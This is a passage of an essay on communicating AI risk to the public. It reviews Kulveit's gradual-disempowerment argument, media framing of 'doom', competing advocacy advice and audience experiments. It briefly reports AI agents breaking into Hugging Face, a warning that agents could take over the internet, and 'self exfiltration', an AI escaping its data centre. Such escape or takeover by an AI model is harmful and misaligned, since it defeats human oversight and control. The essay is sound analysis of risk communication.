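States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. The researchers point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments depend less on taxing their citizens, they have less need to listen to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits, the obvious remedy, could make this worse, because citizens would depend on the state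 more than ever while the state depended on them less.

The herd reappears in the paper as "cattle in an industrial farm", which get their food and shelter from an operation they can't understand or change. This version is more exact than the one in the post because it doesn't require a farmer with plans for the cows, only an economy that has stopped responding to them. Kulveit and colleagues also think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and might lose the means to secure them.

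All this is an argument from economics and history, and the researchers don't claim to have observed the process. Its weakest part is probably its expectations about how people will react, which Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, while protest and political conflict hardly slow anything down. He adds that expectations can change the outcome. A bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a society that expects to lose control to AI may revolt or change course long before that happens.

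Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "Not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also propose countermeasures, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The dispute is therefore about how strong resistance would be. A researcher who warns about disempowerment on the radio must hope that Jedlička is at least partly right.

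Kulveit brought the part about the state to a Czech audience in the podcast *Chyba systému* on 2 October 2026. In the headline of Český rozhlas's article, he warns that AI may lead states to stop needing their citizens and become less democratic. This answers the indifferent listener better than a sentence about humanity's future, because a pensioner who doesn't care what happens to the people at Davos will care whether the government still has a reason to pay pensions.

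In the same interview, Kulveit uses a comparison with early 2020 to argue that calm is poor evidence of safety. The comparison also reminds listeners of a disaster that they lived through and that governments could do something about. It fits a sudden surge in AI abilities better than a slow loss of influence. In 2020 anyone could follow the infection counts, but a country whose people are losing their influence may look rich and well run. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that could serve the same purpose as infection counts, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

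### What the headline keeps

An interviewee's careful wording may be lost in editing. The Czech headline that ranked AI above nuclear war as a threat is much closer to doom than to losing control. The security expert Bruce Schneier was similarly surprised in 2023, after he signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier writes that he doesn't expect AI to cause human extinction and had taken the statement to mean a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers reported that AI could lead to extinction, which was understandable because the statement used that word.

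Gradual disempowerment has also been presented as doom. CBS News introduced it to American readers in October 2026 under the headline "The AI doom scenario you've never heard of", which continued that it "may be the hardest to stop". Czech Radio's headline earlier that month stayed much closer to Kulveit's framing, perhaps because Czech Radio had a definite harm to report. An editor who hears only that people may "lose control" has to work out what that would mean for readers, and the obvious guess is that people would die.

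## Competing advice and the evidence on how audiences respond

When Kulveit published his post, people worried about AI were already arguing over how alarming they should sound in public, whether to explain or campaign, and who should speak. Most of the advice rested on anecdotes. Researchers have since run experiments on audiences, but these test only some of what Kulveit recommends.

### How strongly to speak

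About three weeks before Kulveit's post, *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was very different from Kulveit's interviews.

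Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, defended such bluntness in mid-2025, shortly before the book came out. He advises people to say plainly and without embarrassment what danger actually worries them, because listeners who sense shame conclude that the idea is shameful. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was already worried that superintelligence would wipe people out, perhaps starting within three years.

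Soares also points to the early praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The enthusiasts had agreed to look at a book manuscript, which few radio listeners would do. One reader objected that such stories show which beliefs go over well but give little evidence about how to express them.

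Soares's political example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. Soares thinks the bill's supporters undermined their own case, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both views.

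People can speak with courage without predicting extinction. Another reader, who didn't believe the book's title, suggested that people find the position they can state without flinching, and state it. Kulveit's interviews meet this standard, because Kulveit does think a gradual loss of control is the more likely outcome.

In mid-2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried instead that warnings about AI were succeeding too early. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, the public would first see years of benefits and ordinary harms, and by 2028 "that whole 2023 furore" might look silly, just as the real danger was approaching. The writer advised speakers to say that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study bias and other present harms, since those researchers might soon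 seem to have been right.

Commenters disagreed about this forecast. Some expected AI to remain so impressive that nobody would think the warnings foolish, and the writer conceded that this was plausible or even likely. Another replied that impressive and useful products would make AI look harmless.

In late 2026 the optimistic commenters seem closer to the truth. No catastrophe has happened, but after AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, few people could call the earlier warnings silly. Newer predictions now carry the risk of being remembered as false alarms. Český rozhlas reports that Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause billions in damage. If nothing like that happens by the autumn of 2027, people will remember the deadline. Kulveit's gradual story gives no date,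 so it is less likely to embarrass him but also harder to check.

### Explaining or campaigning

Kulveit's preference for explaining had support from another LessWrong writer, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and posted advice on public persuasion the same spring. This writer wanted to change minds, but by listening, showing respect and letting people go away to think. The writer cited climate change as a warning, saying that half the public became more sceptical even as the evidence grew stronger. Overstating certainty can cause this. A speaker may have reasons for saying that doom is 99 percent certain under particular assumptions, but a busy listener will decide the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions.

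The same writer found laypeople surprisingly easy to convince and experts very hard. A first conversation with a friend who had worked at DeepMind went badly. In a calmer one, the writer learned that the friend expected dangerous AI in about thirty years, if ever, and so saw no point in worrying yet. This matters for Kulveit's approach because, as the writer noted, governments tend to follow experts. If the public is frightened and the experts aren't, politicians may pass rules that look strict but have little effect.

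Campaigners want speakers to make a demand. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Bagiński, 2025) urges people who joined AI companies to make AI safer, but who privately think the race is unacceptably dangerous, to say so in public and support a ban on AGI. Lab employees responded in the comments. One at Google DeepMind thought a ban was politically hopeless, and expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce its author's influence inside the company. Another commenter disagreed, replying that policymakers look to the labs for signs of danger, and that the silence of worried researchers helps convince them that all is well.

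Explaining the risk can leave listeners worried but with nothing to ask for. Someone who accepts that a deeply embedded AI system would be as hard to shut down as the stock exchange still doesn't know which law to support. But a campaign that demands a ban will lose listeners who share the worry but think a ban is impossible.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement should work with the public's existing anger, including its sense of unfairness. It suggests that traditional AI safety advocates may have to give up some control over their story. Kulveit would presumably hesitate to do this, because he warned that sets of ideas are easier to summon than to control. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* is closer to Kulveit's advice. It recommends starting from shared values, speaking plainly and personally, and keeping the conversation constructive.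 However, the same organisation published the 2023 statement on extinction, and the headlines about that statement surprised Schneier.

### Who should speak

Kulveit hoped for more speakers from universities and from technology companies outside the race. The Google DeepMind researcher's account of media work gives a good reason for this. As the researcher understands it, large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines. Their communications departments often demand the right to edit podcasts. Employees can sometimes say alarming things in jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI escaping the data centre. The researcher concluded that audiences should never assume a company's representative is fully speaking their mind.

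How freely employees can speak varies between companies. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless", thought a global moratorium would be an improvement, and reported that saying such things inside the company carried little penalty. But a radio listener cannot tell how free a particular guest is to speak.

Amodei's September warning shows how a speaker's affiliation can undermine a message. He proposed a three-part plan for slowing down, and Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its rivals, promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its work. The warning could be true despite Petr Koubský's suspicion about stock-market plans, but that suspicion meant Czech listeners had to judge an American company's motives before they could think about the danger. They wouldn't have had to do so if a Prague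 academic had said the same thing.

Academics have a weakness too, because they usually can't see unreleased models. Former employees, whom Kulveit's short list doesn't mention, have some inside knowledge and more freedom. Jacob Coxon's warnings probably reached more people because he had just given up his job. Someone who has quit is harder to accuse of advertising, though a reporter may ask about old grievances instead.

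### What the interviews achieved

One reader of Kulveit's post had expected to learn the strategy's results but found mostly tactics and reasons why they ought to work. Kulveit replied, "in an informal and biased way", that public debate had probably become marginally saner, but added that this was hard to evaluate. It was not yet clear whether a better-informed debate would improve policy. Kulveit would "glomarize" about direct talks with policymakers, neither confirming nor denying that they took place, so outsiders can't count political influence as either a success or a failure.

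As a more tangible result, Kulveit mentioned a steady stream of people asking to work with the ACS group, which had almost no capacity to take them on.

A small 2023 study found that fears, including fear of an apocalypse, dominated Czech coverage of ChatGPT. This is a reason to doubt that calm interviews had set the tone. It doesn't refute Kulveit, though, because he claimed only that the Czech debate was slightly more sensible than the English one, and English coverage may have been even worse.

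### Experiments on explanations and fear

The best evidence that explaining can change minds comes from a related subject. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", and weeks later asked their views on using AI in public decisions. Working for the AI made little difference, but factual information about the technology shifted opinions significantly. This supports Kulveit's optimism that the public will respond to information, although a government's use of an algorithm is much easier to picture than a gradual loss of control.

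Noah Wilson ran a pilot in which about 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterward, 79 percent reported more concern and 80 percent reported more support for federal regulation. The true effect is probably smaller, because participants were judging how much their own views had changed right after reading material meant to change them.

Kulveit's use of comparisons also has some support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports on an experiment with stories and finds vivid ones promising, particularly those that put a human face on the risk. It also suggests using analogies that people can easily imagine, such as AI systems earning money and renting hardware until there are billions of them. Kulveit's stock exchange comparison is easy to imagine but has no human face, unlike "your kids will die", the sentence he rejects.

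*Paper Summary* describes one of the earliest experiments on warnings of extinction, in which Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory studied how well media items raised awareness of the risk among the American and Dutch public. A commenter cautioned that people recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, participants rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item. The median rose by more than 2.5 points in the survey that used *The Economist*. The follow-up suggests that trusted outlets may have more influence, which would fit Kulveit's wish for speakers with respectable affiliations. But the items differed in content as well as source, so a proper test would attach different names to the same text.

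Hoes and Gilardi ran a much larger and better controlled set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their three preregistered studies from 2024 had 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

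The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple testing, and there was no such drop in the third study. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

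These experiments address the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from bias or misinformation, which Kulveit never made. They bear only on the summoning half of his remark about summoning and controlling. Five headlines are enough to strengthen the belief a little, but a survey taken straight afterwards can't show what people do with it later. The researchers also treated existential risk as one narrative, in which AI escapes human control, possibly leading to catastrophe, so their results can't show whether people respond differently to Kulveit's preferred framing than to talk of extinction.

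Fear seems to help with some goals. An Oxford master's student tested fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk on 1,200 Americans. The fearful messages made people see the risk as greatest and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful ones increased support for regulation in general the most, because they also made people believe that regulation could work. Both made people more willing to read about the risks and discuss them. The results suggest that calm speakers should say what would help, which Kulveit's advice to explain doesn't require.

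Live events can also change people's views substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. But this was not a typical audience, since they had come to an event about human extinction and their median estimate was already 50 percent beforehand.

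### Messages that make people act

People agree fairly easily that AI risk should be a priority. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025, however, people in five Western countries ranked AI low among the problems they cared about, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study therefore examined which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

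The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, which makes small differences visible. It also means that some theme has to come last, even if every message would move people to act. So the result shows that existential risk was less compelling than the other themes. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond their data when they conclude that it doesn't work as a theme for engaging the public. They work for organisations that want to mobilise people, and they measured what people said would move them, not whether they acted. They acknowledge that their explanation,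 that people push away thoughts of death and struggle to imagine exponential growth, comes from research on other subjects.

A British experiment reportedly did measure action. Social Change Lab had sought funding for message experiments in Britain and the US in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and a tech founder new to AI safety describes the British results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index is presumably relative, since its top score is exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

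This account is second-hand and needs some caution. It misstates one of Trippenbach and colleagues' three psychological barriers, listing the lack of a hero to root for instead of the lack of personal experience. It also reports a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and colleagues cite the same foundation's research among polls in which such concern held steady at around 60 percent. The surveys may have asked different questions, but quoting only one of these figures will give a misleading picture of how the public feels about Kulveit's main theme.

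Still, extinction came last under two quite different methods, which supports Kulveit's decision not to lead with it. The support for the alternative is weaker, because Trippenbach and colleagues had no separate theme for loss of control, and a slow loss of influence over the economy may strike people as even more abstract than extinction. Their focus groups are a little more encouraging, since some participants already connected AI with a wider loss of control over their lives, and many felt that technology was something that happened to them. The commenter redbird had found this feeling of powerlessness to be an obstacle, but it could be a starting point if the speaker begins with a job or a child's chatbot and then moves to broader concerns.

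These results don't include the comparison Kulveit most needs, between extinction and a gradual loss of control. They also don't test whether a gradual loss of control is easier to understand than a sudden takeover. Most of the experiments measured concern, support or willingness to act, but Kulveit's stated aim was understanding, and a listener can sign a petition after badly misunderstanding the problem. The claims about the doom memeplex are even further from being tested, since researchers would have to follow believers and AI companies for years.
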